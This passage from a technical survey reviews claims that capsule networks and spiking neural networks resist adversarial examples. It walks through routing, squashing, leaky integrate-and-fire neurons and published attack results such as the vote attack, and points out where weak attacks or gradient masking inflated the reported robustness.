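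Each lower capsule i predicts the output of each higher capsule j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix. Researchers call this prediction a vote:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The higher capsule adds up its votes, weighted by coupling coefficients cᵢⱼ, and applies a squashing function that keeps the direction of the total but limits its length:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

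A total of length 3 becomes an output of length 0.90, and a total of length 0.3 becomes one of length 0.08.

Routing by agreement sets the coupling coefficients. At first, each lower capsule divides its influence equally among the higher capsules. The network then computes the outputs vⱼ, measures how well each vote agrees with the corresponding output (the dot product ûᵢⱼ·vⱼ), and shifts each lower capsule's influence toward the higher capsules whose outputs agree with its votes. It usually does this for three rounds.

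For example, suppose two lower capsules vote on classes A and B. Both vote (3, 0) for A, but for B one votes (3, 0) and the other votes (−3, 0). With coefficients of 0.5, the total for A is (3, 0) and the total for B is (0, 0), so the outputs have lengths 0.90 and 0. Each vote for A has an agreement of 2.7, which raises its coefficient from 0.5 to 0.94. By the third round the coefficient is above 0.99 and the output for A has length 0.97.

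Sabour and colleagues also trained a decoder, a small network that reconstructs the input image from the output capsule of the correct class, with all other output capsules set to zero. This class-conditional reconstruction pushes each output capsule to store what its digit looks like.

Capsule networks might resist attacks because small changes that add up in an ordinary unit would have to produce votes that agree in a capsule network. *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) describes routing as a filter that reduces the influence of votes far from the consensus. This is a good argument for resistance to random noise, but an attacker with useful gradients can look for changes that make the votes agree on a wrong class.

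### The first claims

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) made the first prominent claim of robustness. Its capsules each have a 4 × 4 matrix that represents their properties and a separate activation probability. Routing treats lower capsules' votes for a higher capsule as points, fits a bell-shaped cluster to them, and reassigns each lower capsule to the clusters that fit its votes best. A tight cluster activates the higher capsule.

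"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" (2018) tested a capsule network on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys in five classes. The network had 310,000 weights and a 1.8% error rate, compared with 4.2 million weights and 5.2% for a convolutional network. Under white-box FGSM, the convolutional network's accuracy fell well below chance (20%) with ε as small as 0.2, while the capsule network's never fell below chance. The capsule network was also much more robust than the convolutional network to an iterative version of the attack.

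Saturated networks had seemed robust because their gradients rounded to zero, so Hinton and colleagues checked for this. The capsule network's gradients had a smaller share of zeros than the convolutional network's and were only about 100 times smaller. Rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nonzero gradients can still point in directions that don't help the attack. The 20% floor is a hint of this, because a working untargeted attack pushes accuracy below chance, while one that only degrades the image leaves accuracy at chance.

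Hinton and colleagues also tested black-box attacks by building adversarial examples on one convolutional network and running them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If capsules had made the network generally hard to fool, some of its white-box advantage should have appeared here too, so much of that advantage probably came from gradients that were hard to follow.

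Hahn and colleagues then removed routing by agreement. In self-routing, each lower capsule computes its own coupling coefficients in one step, by multiplying its vector by a second learned matrix and applying softmax. On CIFAR-10, a self-routing network built on the convolutional layers of ResNet-20 had an 8.17% error rate on clean images, compared with 7.94% for the ordinary ResNet-20. They reported that self-routing was more robust to white-box attacks, including targeted and untargeted FGSM, than the two earlier kinds of routing. They attributed this to averaging, which partly cancels out the errors of many weak predictors.

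The result suggests that whatever robustness capsules have does not come from agreement between them, but it does not rule out gradient masking. Self-routing computes class scores by averaging softmax outputs, and the gradient through a softmax is almost zero when its output is close to 0 or 1. An attack on the values before the softmax would avoid this problem.

Other early work reported mixed findings on robustness. In *CapsAttacks*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) used a greedy black-box attack to make capsule networks misclassify German traffic signs. *Kernelized Capsule Networks* (2019) acknowledged that existing capsule designs did not guarantee robustness, and claimed to improve it by training on the capsule outputs a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

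### Four attacks

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared capsule and convolutional networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, for example 88.21% and 88.22% on CIFAR-10. They ran four attacks without a fixed perturbation budget and measured how large the successful changes were. The attacks were Carlini-Wagner (aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label), the boundary attack, DeepFool and a universal attack. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear one and moves the image to the nearest class border. The universal attack was a single change, optimized to reduce accuracy on a group of images to below 50%.

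| Average ℓ2 length of the change | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner, capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary, convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Boundary, capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool, convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool, capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
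| Universal, convolutional | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| Universal, capsule | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

The Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks fooled the capsule network with smaller input changes than they needed for the convolutional one on every dataset except MNIST. The capsule network was mostly more robust to DeepFool and the universal attack. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily as" convolutional ones and that it is hard to say which kind is more vulnerable.

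DeepFool's results on capsules look unreliable. It accepts any wrong label, which is an easier goal than the Carlini-Wagner attack's randomly chosen one, and on the convolutional networks it always found smaller changes. On the capsule networks it found larger ones on three of the four datasets. The squashing function may explain this. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Michels and colleagues converted each output length F into a score, arctanh(2F − 1). Substituting F = ‖s‖²/(1 + ‖s‖²) gives

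arctanh(2F − 1) = ½ ln(F / (1 − F)) = ln ‖s‖

so the conversion exactly undoes the squashing. Their description of DeepFool uses the lengths themselves, which barely change when the total s is long. The universal attack relies on FGSM, so it may have had similar trouble.

The table does not prove that the two designs are equally robust. On the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN networks, the smallest average change in the capsule rows is about one and a half times the smallest in the convolutional rows. But the capsule figure comes from a targeted attack, which is harder, so an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would probably have narrowed the gap. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, found much larger changes than the best gradient attack in every column, so it had probably not finished its search.

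Michels and colleagues also tested the changes made for each network on the other. Between 0.8% and 26.1% of the adversarial examples from the three attacks that treat each image separately still worked. These rates are low, as one would expect of images that lie just past a class border. Universal changes transferred better from the convolutional network to the capsule network than in the other direction, although those made on the capsule network were larger.

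### Detection by reconstruction

After this result, Qin, Frosst, Sabour, Hinton and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The idea is that if an attacker makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the decoder will reconstruct a 9, which will not match the input.

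For an input x, the detector computes a reconstruction r(v) from the capsule v of the predicted class and flags the image if the distance ‖r(v) − x‖₂ exceeds a threshold. Qin and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

The study compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters, each with its own decoder. One split its last hidden layer into a group of neurons per class and reconstructed the image from the predicted class's group. The other reconstructed the image from the whole layer. The main measure was the undetected rate, the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector failed to flag.

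Ordinary PGD does not account for the detector. Qin and colleagues therefore designed a reconstructive attack that alternates between steps that raise the classification loss and steps that reduce the distance between the image and its reconstruction. A weight β balances the two, and they tuned it for each network to make the attack as strong as possible. The table shows untargeted attacks with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

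| Undetected rate (%) | Capsule | Convolutional, by class | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, reconstructive PGD | 37.9 | 87.7 | 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 51 | 24 | 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, reconstructive PGD | 75.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| SVHN, PGD | 68 | 89 | 92 |
| SVHN, reconstructive PGD | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

The detector caught every PGD example on MNIST, but the attack designed with the detector in mind fooled it on more than a third of the images. On SVHN the detector was almost useless for all three networks. Qin and colleagues explained that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for color photographs. They also expected that reconstructing a whole image from one class's capsule would make little sense for pictures with backgrounds.

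The capsule network's advantage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was partly due to its classifier. On MNIST, the targeted reconstructive attack produced the chosen label on 50.7% of images for the capsule network, compared with 98.6% and 95.5% for the other two networks, so this result depends on how well PGD can attack capsules.

Qin and colleagues also argued that some of the remaining errors were not real errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack often turned one class into a similar-looking one but rarely into a very different one, a pattern the convolutional networks did not show. On SVHN, many altered images looked like the target digit. Krotov and Hopfield had made the same kind of argument about the "ghost" digits of their associative memories. The budget on SVHN was 25/255, about three times the usual one for small color images, which leaves plenty of room for visible changes. The budget alone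 does not explain the difference, though, because the convolutional networks' adversarial examples rarely looked like the target class at the same budget.

### The vote attack

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) investigated why PGD worked poorly on capsules. They trained a ResNet-18 and a capsule network that used ResNet-18's convolutional layers to produce 1,024 lower capsules. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92.18% and 92.80%.

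They first attacked the output capsules in the standard way, using the logarithm of each capsule's length as the class score. Softmax then gives each class a probability proportional to its capsule's length. If the correct capsule has length 0.97 and the other nine have length 0.05, the correct class gets 0.97/1.42, or 68%. The cross-entropy gradient therefore does not round to zero, as it did for the Max-Mahalanobis network and some binarized ones. PGD with a budget of 0.031 still left the capsule network with 17.3% accuracy, compared with 0% for the ResNet.

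Gu and colleagues suspected that routing was obscuring the gradient. Each round of routing depends on the previous one, so a change in the image affects both the votes and their weights. They considered using BPDA but found it hard to design a smooth substitute for several rounds of routing.

Their solution was to leave routing out of the attack. The vote attack averages all N votes for a class with equal weight, squashes the average, and uses the logarithm of its length as the score:

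zⱼ = log ‖g((1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢⱼ)‖

Here g is the squashing function. PGD then raises the cross-entropy loss of these scores, and the attacker tests the resulting image on the real network, with routing. The attack works because each vote already belongs to a particular class. Corrupted votes also change the routing weights, so the error reaches the output.

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, except in the rows marked Carlini-Wagner, where the ℓ2 budget was 1.0. The PGD budget on SVHN was 0.047. In the last two rows, both networks were adversarially trained.

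| Robust accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | Capsules, outputs attacked | Capsules, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 17.3 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 43.91 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 36.05 | 33.40 | 30.44 |

Attacking the votes removed about three quarters of the apparent PGD robustness on both datasets. It also cut PGD's time per image from 472 to 415 milliseconds. With adversarial training, the capsule network matched the ResNet in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but was nearly six points behind on SVHN. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 75.0% compared with 79.45%.

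Including the vote attack in adversarial training raised the capsule network's accuracy under that attack to 44.12% on CIFAR-10 and 34.92% on SVHN. The difference from the ResNet's accuracy is within the variation between runs on CIFAR-10, but the capsule network is still less accurate on SVHN. Training on the vote attack alone did not work, because the network could adapt its routing to get around the perturbations.

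Gu and colleagues measured the angle between each vote and the output capsule of the correct class to see what each attack did. On clean images, most votes pointed roughly the same way as the capsule. The attack on the outputs made most votes nearly perpendicular to the capsule, which cancelled their effect. The vote attack made more votes point against the capsule and strengthened the votes for the leading wrong class.

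Accuracy under attack depended heavily on how the attack combined the votes. Squashing each vote before averaging gave similar results, with 4.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left accuracy at 43.31%, because a few votes with large losses dominated the gradient. Testing only that version would have made a network with almost no robustness appear highly robust.

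The vote attack may avoid the flat part of the squashing function as well as the routing. In the first round of routing, each class's total is one tenth of the sum of its votes. The vote attack uses the average of the 1,024 votes, which points in the same direction but is about 100 times shorter, so it falls outside the flat part. Cutting a total of length 3 by 10% shortens the output by only about 2%, while the same cut to a very short total shortens it by 19%. An attack that used ln ‖s‖ as the score, as Michels and colleagues did, would remove the squashing and keep the routing. Comparing it with the vote attack would show how much of the masking came from squashing and how much from routing.

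### What remained

Gu and colleagues did not consider the remaining gap of about five to eight points real robustness. One of their two reasons was that a capsule network's transformation matrices give it more parameters than its convolutional counterpart. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) found that larger networks of the same type were more robust under both PGD and AutoAttack. But the matrices add only about 1.3 million weights to a ResNet-18 of about 11 million, so size is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

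Their other reason, that stronger attacks might lower the figure further, is more convincing, and their own transfer results support it. Adversarial examples that they built on a ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time. The white-box vote attack succeeded on only about 95% of images, so it missed some adversarial examples. The ResNet-18 and the capsule network share the same type of convolutional layers, which probably helped the transfer.

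A white-box attack stronger than the vote attack also seems possible. The vote attack omits routing from both the forward and backward passes, which can weaken it. An attacker could instead run the real routing in the forward pass and hold its coupling coefficients fixed when computing the gradient.

Gu and colleagues then combined the vote attack with the reconstructive attack and tested the combination on the original capsule design. On Fashion-MNIST with PGD, attacking the votes instead of the outputs raised the undetected rate from 78.2% to 86.1%. The two convolutional networks with decoders had undetected rates of 81.2% (reconstruction by class) and 92.1% (reconstruction from the whole layer) in the same test, so capsules no longer had the best detector. The vote attack also raised the capsule network's undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. Its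 images looked much like the output attack's, with perturbations of similar size, and some again resembled the target class.

The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) misreports an attack's results as those of a defence. It describes a capsule network trained to resist the vote attack that kept 55.3% of its 94.7% accuracy under PGD. In the results of Gu and colleagues, 94.7% is the attack's success rate on Fashion-MNIST when the attack is not designed to evade the detector, and 55.3% is its undetected rate.

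### RobCaps and later tests

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *RobCaps*. They tested the original capsule network and DeepCaps, a deeper version with fewer parameters, against ResNet-20 and an ordinary convolutional network as deep as DeepCaps. They found capsule networks more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, both to adversarial examples and to shifted, rotated or rescaled images.

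The PGD results depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, DeepCaps had 1.20% accuracy and ResNet-20 had 86.78%. DeepCaps did better on German traffic signs at ε = 0.02 (50.35% against 18.99%) and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005 (37.49% against 1.41%). The ε used for CIFAR-10 is about a sixth of the usual 8/255. DeepCaps has more parameters than ResNet-20, so the ordinary network with the same depth as DeepCaps is the better comparison. That network did worse than DeepCaps on traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

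Marchisio and colleagues used the margin loss of Sabour and colleagues for capsule networks and cross-entropy for the other networks. They do not specify a separate loss for the PGD attack. The margin loss is zero when the correct capsule is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1. If PGD used this loss, it would have no gradient on the images that the network classified most confidently.

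They also replaced the three rounds of routing in DeepCaps with a single pass, which leaves all coupling coefficients equal. In another version, they used self-routing in the last layer. The table shows the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack. A lower success rate suggests more robustness, as does a larger average length of the changes the attack makes to the input.

| Carlini-Wagner attack | MNIST, length | MNIST, success (%) | CIFAR-10, length | CIFAR-10, success (%) |
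|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Convolutional, same depth | 0.95 | 100 | 0.23 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, routing | 1.24 | 86.8 | 0.34 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, no routing | 1.62 | 74.0 | 0.46 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, self-routing | 2.28 | 48.6 | 0.52 | 99.2 |

Routing made DeepCaps easier to attack in this test, and Marchisio and colleagues concluded that it contributes little to robustness. They credited the capsules, which learn hierarchical features. The routing result agrees with *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021), which tested the parts of a capsule network one at a time. It found that routing and the transformation matrices can reduce robustness to shifted or rotated images, overlapping digits and similar changes, and that a simple convolutional network could do better than the full capsule design. It did not test adversarial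 perturbations.

In the ablation, removing routing did not make DeepCaps easier to attack, which complicates the explanation that routing hides the gradient. The squashing functions could also mask the gradient, since they remain in every version and DeepCaps applies them in many layers.

However, the Carlini-Wagner attack in *RobCaps* ran for at most 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, whereas Qin and colleagues had used 1,000. Since the attack has no limit on the size of the change, the 48.6% success rate on MNIST shows that it stopped too early. That rate mostly measures how quickly the attack makes progress, and capsules' small gradients slow it down. On CIFAR-10 nearly every attack succeeded, but DeepCaps needed changes about one and a half times as large as the ordinary network of the same depth did. That advantage could be real, but the attack had only five steps to shrink its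 changes. The study did not use the vote attack.

Later capsule designs have not been tested more strictly. *OrthCaps* (2024), which removes redundant capsules and uses a form of attention for routing, reports 9% higher accuracy than the original capsule network on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.1. It also counts longer attack times and more queries as evidence of robustness, although these measure how much effort an attack takes, not how many adversarial examples exist.

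No study up to 2026 seems to have run AutoAttack on a capsule network. Its Square attack would be an especially useful check because capsule networks are deterministic and the attack doesn't use gradients, which routing and squashing can make unreliable.

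## The first claims for spiking networks, 2019 to 2022

Neurons in a spiking neural network exchange only zeros and ones, as binarized units do, but over many time steps, and they retain part of their earlier input. Researchers developed these networks to imitate the brain and to save energy, since chips such as Intel's Loihi compute only when a spike arrives. From 2019, several groups claimed that spiking networks also resist adversarial examples.

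### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of these studies use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total called the membrane potential, V. At each time step t, part of the old potential leaks away and the weighted input spikes add to what is left. The neuron fires if the potential reaches a threshold θ:

V[t] = λV[t−1] + Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ[t] − θ·O[t−1]

O[t] = 1 if V[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

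Here sᵢ[t] is 1 if input neuron i fired at step t, wᵢ is its weight, and O[t] is the neuron's own output. The leak factor λ is the fraction of the potential that remains after each step, so a neuron with λ = 1 has no leak. The last term in the first equation is the reset, which lowers the potential by θ after a spike.

With λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a total weighted input of 0.5 at every step, the first four steps are:

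| Step | Left over from the step before | Input | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 1.36 − 1 = 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 |

If an attacker lowers the input to 0.45, the neuron still fires once, at step 3. If the attacker raises it to 0.6, the neuron fires at steps 2 and 4, doubling its spike count. As with rounding, small changes to the input often disappear but sometimes grow.

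### From images to spikes

An image has no time dimension, so the designer must spread it over T steps. In Poisson coding, each pixel fires at each step with a probability equal to its brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.3 fires on 30 of 100 steps, give or take 5. In direct coding, the first layer receives the exact pixel values at every step and turns them into spikes. Direct coding has no randomness and needs far fewer steps.

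Poisson noise protects a network less than its size suggests, because the noise in different pixels mostly cancels while an attacker's changes add up. Over 100 steps, the firing rate of the pixel above has a standard deviation of 0.046, more than the usual attack budget of 0.031. But across a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this size typically shifts a weighted sum by about 2.5 times the average weight, compared with about 96 times for an attacker.

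Conversion is one of two common ways to obtain a spiking network. The designer trains an ordinary ReLU network, copies its weights and sets each layer's threshold to the largest input the layer receives on training images. A neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 that receives 0.4 per step fires on 40% of steps, so its firing rate approximates a ReLU output. The approximation is accurate only over hundreds or thousands of steps.

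The alternative is to train the spiking network with gradients, which allows leak and fewer steps. Since the derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere, training replaces it with a surrogate gradient. A common choice is the linear surrogate

γ · max(0, 1 − |z|), where z = V/θ − 1

and γ is a constant. At a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.95 gives 0.95γ, a potential of 0.5 gives 0.5γ, and a potential of 2.5 gives zero. The straight-through estimator does the same job in binarized networks, but here the gradient must also travel back through all the time steps. An attacker can follow the same gradient to the pixels.

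### The first comparisons

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, attacked a spiking network that was 96.2% accurate on MNIST and an ordinary network with the same layers. Their query attack tried small changes to single pixels inside a window, kept those that most helped a chosen wrong class, and stopped when the change became too visible. They showed the result on one image, a 5 that they tried to make the networks classify as a 3.

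The attack fooled the ordinary network after 14 rounds with the smaller window and after 11 with the larger one. The spiking network never changed its answer with the smaller window. With the larger window it answered 3 at round 9, with a probability of 50.6%, and went back to 5 at round 10. Marchisio and colleagues ended by asking what makes spiking networks more robust to targeted attacks.

One digit isn't enough to answer that question, and the erratic probabilities suggest a simpler explanation. This network fires at random, so the noise can hide the effect of changing a single pixel, as it does in query attacks on other random networks. The attack's brief success at round 9 also took only about half as much visible change as it had on the ordinary network.

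The first larger comparison found spiking networks mostly less robust than ordinary ones when the attacker knew the weights. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 in three versions: an ordinary one (89.5% accuracy), a spiking one converted from an ordinary network (85.6%, with 2,000 time steps) and one trained directly on spikes (87.1%, with 70 time steps). They attacked each spiking network by loading its weights into an ordinary network and following that network's gradient.

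White-box FGSM at 8/255 cut the ordinary network's accuracy by 27.8 points to 61.7%, the converted spiking network's by 43.5 points to 42.1%, and the spike-trained network's by 35.5 points to 51.6%. The spiking networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary one only under a targeted iterative attack. The 61.7% is high for an undefended network. Pixel values seem to have run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which would make the attack budget half its usual size.

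The spiking networks did better under transfer attacks, in which all three versions faced the same adversarial examples. Sharmin and colleagues suggested that the randomness of spiking helps. But they scored each network by the accuracy it lost, which favours networks that start with lower accuracy, as both spiking networks did. Increasing the attack from two steps to seven made little difference, which may mean the attack was not searching well.

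### Deep spiking networks in 2020

The group's next study, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020), made the stronger claim that spiking networks are inherently robust. It used a small network (VGG5) and a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and an 11-layer network (VGG11) on CIFAR-100. The converted versions ran for 2,500 steps. The spike-trained versions were converted networks trained further with surrogate gradients, and ran for 100 or 200 steps. All used Poisson coding.

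This time the white-box attack used the surrogate gradient. It accumulated the gradient at the first layer over all time steps and treated the average of the random input spikes as the image. The budget was 8/255, and PGD took seven steps. The transfer attacks used a separately trained ordinary network of the same design.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
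|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, ordinary | 90.0 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| VGG5, converted | 89.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| VGG5, spike-trained | 89.3 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, ordinary | 88.0 | 28.9 | 1.9 | 56.7 | 41.5 |
| ResNet20, converted | 87.5 | 28.8 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 41.6 |
| ResNet20, spike-trained | 86.1 | 31.3 | 4.9 | 56.8 | 46.5 |
| VGG11 (CIFAR-100), ordinary | 67.1 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
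| VGG11 (CIFAR-100), converted | 66.8 | 10.5 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| VGG11 (CIFAR-100), spike-trained | 64.4 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 21.4 | 16.5 |

Seven steps of PGD brought every network below 9% accuracy. The spike-trained networks led by two or three points on CIFAR-10 and trailed by about two on CIFAR-100. They did best against transferred PGD, with leads of 6.7, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Even these leads are uncertain, because Sharmin and colleagues reported the transferred attacks on VGG5 in two tables that differ by about as much as the leads themselves. The FGSM figures are almost identical in both, but in the second table accuracy under PGD is 4.7% for the ordinary network, 11.6% for the converted one and 9.7% for the spike-trained one.

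The study also contradicted a 2019 finding that adversarial examples built on spiking networks were stronger than those built on ordinary ones. FGSM examples built on one ordinary VGG5 reduced another's accuracy to 18.9%, while those built on spiking networks reduced it only to 31 to 33%. The 2019 attack had replaced the spiking neurons with ordinary units, whereas the 2020 attack used surrogate gradients. The surrogate gradients may have made the attack weaker, in which case the white-box figures for the spike-trained networks are too high. The networks also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

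### Input coding, time steps and leak

Sharmin and colleagues attributed the robustness they saw partly to spikes making the input discrete, and coarser when there are fewer time steps. When they trained VGG5 with 50 steps instead of 150, accuracy under transferred FGSM rose by about 5 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4. Rounding the pixels to 2 bits instead of 4 raised accuracy under attack further. Converted networks gained only from the rounding, since they average over so many steps that the input is nearly continuous again.

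The other reason was the leaky neuron. They fed a clean image and its adversarial version through a layer of ReLU units and a layer of leaky neurons. The difference between the two images had a length of 0.6 before and after the ReLU layer, but 0.3 after the leaky one. This reduction would help only if the leaky layer shrank the perturbation more than the image, and the comparison doesn't show whether it did.

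More leak makes a neuron ignore weak input. If the input per step is a tenth of the threshold, a neuron without leak fires every 10 steps. With λ = 0.95 it needs 14 steps, and with λ = 0.9 it never fires. Lowering λ to 0.95 raised VGG5's accuracy under transferred attacks by 3 to 6 points and changed its clean accuracy by no more than about 2 points.

All this evidence on time steps and leak comes from attacks transferred from ordinary networks. Fewer steps and more leak make a spiking network less like an ordinary one, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness, as it was for binarized networks.

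Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, supported the claim with heat maps of the image regions a network relies on. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an FGSM attack at 4/255 changed a spiking network's maps less than an ordinary network's, and the spiking network also kept more accuracy. They attributed this to the spiking network accumulating information over time. They drew its maps without gradients because the errors in surrogate gradients build up from layer to layer and blur the maps, but their attack on it used surrogate gradients.

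### An attack that respects spikes

*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how badly these gradients can fail. Its surrogate was a rectangle, constant when the potential is close to the threshold and zero elsewhere. Of the 500 images tested from each dataset, 436 MNIST digits and 103 CIFAR-10 images had a first attack gradient of exactly zero at every input value.

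When the gradient vanished, Liang and colleagues flipped about 5% of the input spikes at random and tried again. Event cameras record changes in brightness as spikes, so each input value is zero or one, and an attacker can't change it by a small amount such as 0.03. For this data, Liang and colleagues used the size of each gradient value as the probability of selecting that position, and its sign to decide whether to add or remove a spike.

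Networks trained with cross-entropy were still hard to push toward a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 40.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for networks trained with squared error. Liang and colleagues noticed that the next-to-last layer fired more and more during the attack. They raised its threshold while building the adversarial examples, which reduced the firing, and then tested the examples on the unchanged network. The success rate rose to about 100% on both image datasets.

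They still concluded that spiking networks are more robust than ordinary ones, because the attack needed larger changes and because examples built on ordinary networks fooled the spiking ones less than 12% of the time. Neither reason is strong, because an attack that sometimes has to move at random will make larger changes than necessary, and one that stops as soon as the label flips produces examples that transfer poorly to other networks.

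### Threshold and time window as settings

If robustness depends on how the neurons work, a designer might tune the neurons to improve it. El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (*Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, 2020) trained a spiking LeNet-5 on MNIST with many combinations of firing threshold and time window (the number of steps for which the network sees the image). They discarded combinations with less than 70% clean accuracy and attacked the others with white-box PGD.

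At ε = 1, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for a network with a threshold of 0.25 and a window of 56, but only from 97% to about 91% for one with a threshold of 0.75 and a window of 72. At the best setting, a threshold of 1 and a window of 48, the spiking network beat an ordinary LeNet-5 by up to 85 points, but at another setting it did worse. El-Allami and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are inherently robust, but only with the right parameters.

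The 91% is a warning sign. If pixels run from 0 to 1, no network can have a true robust accuracy of 91% at ε = 1, because half that budget can turn any image gray. If pixels were standardized in the usual way for MNIST, ε = 1 would equal about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the result would rival adversarial training without using it. Changing the threshold also changes how far the potentials lie from it, which affects how much gradient the surrogate gives the attacker. The "sweet spots" may therefore be settings at which PGD gets stuck.

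With the threshold at 1, the network was less robust with a window of 32 steps than with one of 48, which also fits poorly with the idea that fewer steps help.

### Training with crafted noise

Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*, first asked whether the earlier claims hold for spiking networks with direct coding, which by then needed only 6 to 10 time steps to be accurate. The claims mostly did not hold. Using fewer steps did not improve robustness, and leak reduced perturbations only within a certain range.

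They then proposed a training method that divides the time steps into two halves and updates the weights after each. After the first half, it also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts each pixel by between 0.008 and 0.025 in the direction that raises the loss, so the network trains on a slightly adversarial image in the second half. The method took no extra training time. Random noise of the same size gave no noticeable benefit. Because the method is a form of adversarial training, any robustness it adds is not inherent to spiking networks.

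The table shows accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The transferred attacks came from a separately trained copy of each network.

| Accuracy under PGD (%) | Ordinary | Spiking | HIRE-SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10, white-box | 2.0 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10, white-box | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100, white-box | 8.2 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100, white-box | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
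| VGG5, CIFAR-10, transferred | 6.4 | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10, transferred | 4.3 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100, transferred | 15.3 | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100, transferred | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.1 |

The plain spiking networks did worse than ordinary ones in every row except the two for VGG5. HIRE-SNN mostly made up the difference and led the ordinary networks by at most 8.5 points. Kundu and colleagues checked for the five signs of gradient masking and found none. But accuracy on VGG5 kept falling until PGD reached about 40 steps, so the seven-step figures overstate robustness.

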